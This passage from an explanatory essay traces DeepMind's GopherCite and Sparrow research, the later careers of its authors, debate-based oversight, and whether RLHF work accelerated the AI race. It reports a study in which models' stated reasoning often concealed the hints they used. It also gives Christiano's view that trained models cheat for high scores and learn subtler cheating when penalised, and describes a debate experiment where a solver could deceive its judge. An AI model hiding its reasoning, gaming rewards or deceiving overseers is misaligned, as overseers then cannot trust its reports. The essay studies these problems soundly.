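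Mathematical results on debate prove that debaters with unlimited computing power could help a limited judge answer extremely hard questions. They do not remove these doubts, because real systems have limited power too and the human judges must also be right often enough. Quotations and rater assistance address only the accuracy of the judges. Buhl and colleagues wrote that a strong argument of this kind was not yet possible.

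### Where the lead authors went

Geoffrey Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on Sparrow. He moved to government in 2024, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. In a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he was still chief scientist of the UK AISI and discussed why current safety techniques may fall short. His work there is the clearest continuation outside Google of the plan for debate.

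Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, two of Sparrow's lead authors, moved to OpenAI. Both co-wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code to help human reviewers. CriticGPT was a practical attempt at the AI assistance that the Sparrow paper had described. Jain and colleagues describe its results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

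Amelia Glaese also went to OpenAI. She co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which describes how OpenAI taught models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before replying. Sparrow, by contrast, had learned from a separate model that was given the rules.

Jacob Menick, one of GopherCite's lead authors, joined OpenAI, which credited him in 2024 as one of the leaders of GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. Vladimir Mikulik, another lead author, took part in the fact-checking study before leaving Google DeepMind, then worked at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only about a quarter of the time. Filan had asked a similar question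 about GopherCite, whether the evidence a model shows is the real reason for its answer.

The authorship of these papers is documented, but it is an inference that the authors took specific methods from GopherCite or Sparrow with them. The inference is stronger for CriticGPT than for GPT-4o mini, because CriticGPT shares a purpose with the 2022 plan.

Some of the Sparrow team stayed, including Rory Greig, who gave a talk on Sparrow in Edinburgh in February 2023. The talk's abstract, on the Bayes Centre's page *Building Safer Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements* (2023), includes the question of whether dialogue could help achieve longer-term safety goals. Greig later worked on both the fact-checking study and the 2026 debate experiment.

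### How far each aim got

Of the three aims of GopherCite and Sparrow, protecting users made it furthest into products. Google's assistants now cite sources for many answers, though they usually link to the sources instead of quoting them. In the fact-checking study, people did best when they saw the sources' wording without a conclusion. That result may not apply to ordinary readers, who are not paid to check answers, but it does not support the format Google chose.

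Google DeepMind continued to research how to inform raters, with some of the same people and much the same kind of quoted evidence. Jain and colleagues say that others can apply their findings directly to judging the factual accuracy of language models. They do not say whether Google used such quotations when collecting ratings to train Gemini.

Google DeepMind and the UK institute also continued preparing for debate. Their work has produced a successful training experiment and a list of unsolved problems, but there is no evidence yet that anyone uses debate to supervise a model in public use. The experiments have also used quotations less than Irving planned. In the 2024 study, debaters quoted from an article, but the later training work dealt with mathematics, where there is little to quote.

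### Did the research speed up the race?

Training that makes a chatbot more truthful and better behaved also makes it easier to sell. If that commercial success draws more money into AI, companies may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. On this view, research like GopherCite and Sparrow may have increased the risk from AI more than it reduced it.

Irving accepted much of this in 2022, when he told Filan that his methods increase capability by using a weak signal from people to make a model do powerful things. He said the risk of accelerating advanced AI was a fair concern, and that he had chosen to take that risk. He argued that people's understanding of AI has to keep pace with its abilities, and that no method of supervision can achieve this without also making models more useful.

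The idea that RLHF, the method behind both systems, had this commercial effect is well supported. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, credits RLHF with making the public release of chatbots possible and giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

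Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, now says the method will probably break down at some point as AI improves. According to Wiblin, Christiano also argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, RLHF's commercial benefits arrived years before a lasting solution to the safety problem.

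In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work by arguing that other people would have developed the same techniques anyway, and that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make progress on harder problems. Both arguments also apply to DeepMind.

The first reply fits the record on ChatGPT. OpenAI had published WebGPT before GopherCite, and it had been training models with human feedback for years. ChatGPT came out ten weeks after the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow could not have contributed much to it. DeepMind never released Sparrow, so the chatbot itself brought in no users or revenue.

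DeepMind published its methods in detail, and OpenAI's researchers later discussed Sparrow when they developed their own training with rules. Several lead authors moved to OpenAI. Hassabis has said that Google also reused what it learned from Sparrow. All this may have helped both companies improve their products, but nobody has measured by how much.

The first reply, that others would have built the same systems without DeepMind, also implies that they would probably have gained most of the same safety benefits. And any company in a race can say that its rivals would have done the work anyway, even when their combined efforts speed up the race.

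The later experiments better support the second reply. Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to benefit from debates. The 2026 study's most important result was that a critic kept the solver from deceiving the judge. The study found this only by training a capable model on problems it had not yet mastered. Researchers could not have found it through theory or with a much weaker system.

That justifies testing safety methods on capable models, which a company can do without selling the models, as DeepMind did with Sparrow. It doesn't show that publishing every detail was necessary, although publication let outsiders find the flaws and other laboratories use the safety methods. Safety research can also improve capability. The critic that protected the judge in 2026 also made Gemini better at mathematics, and a company could adopt it for that reason alone.
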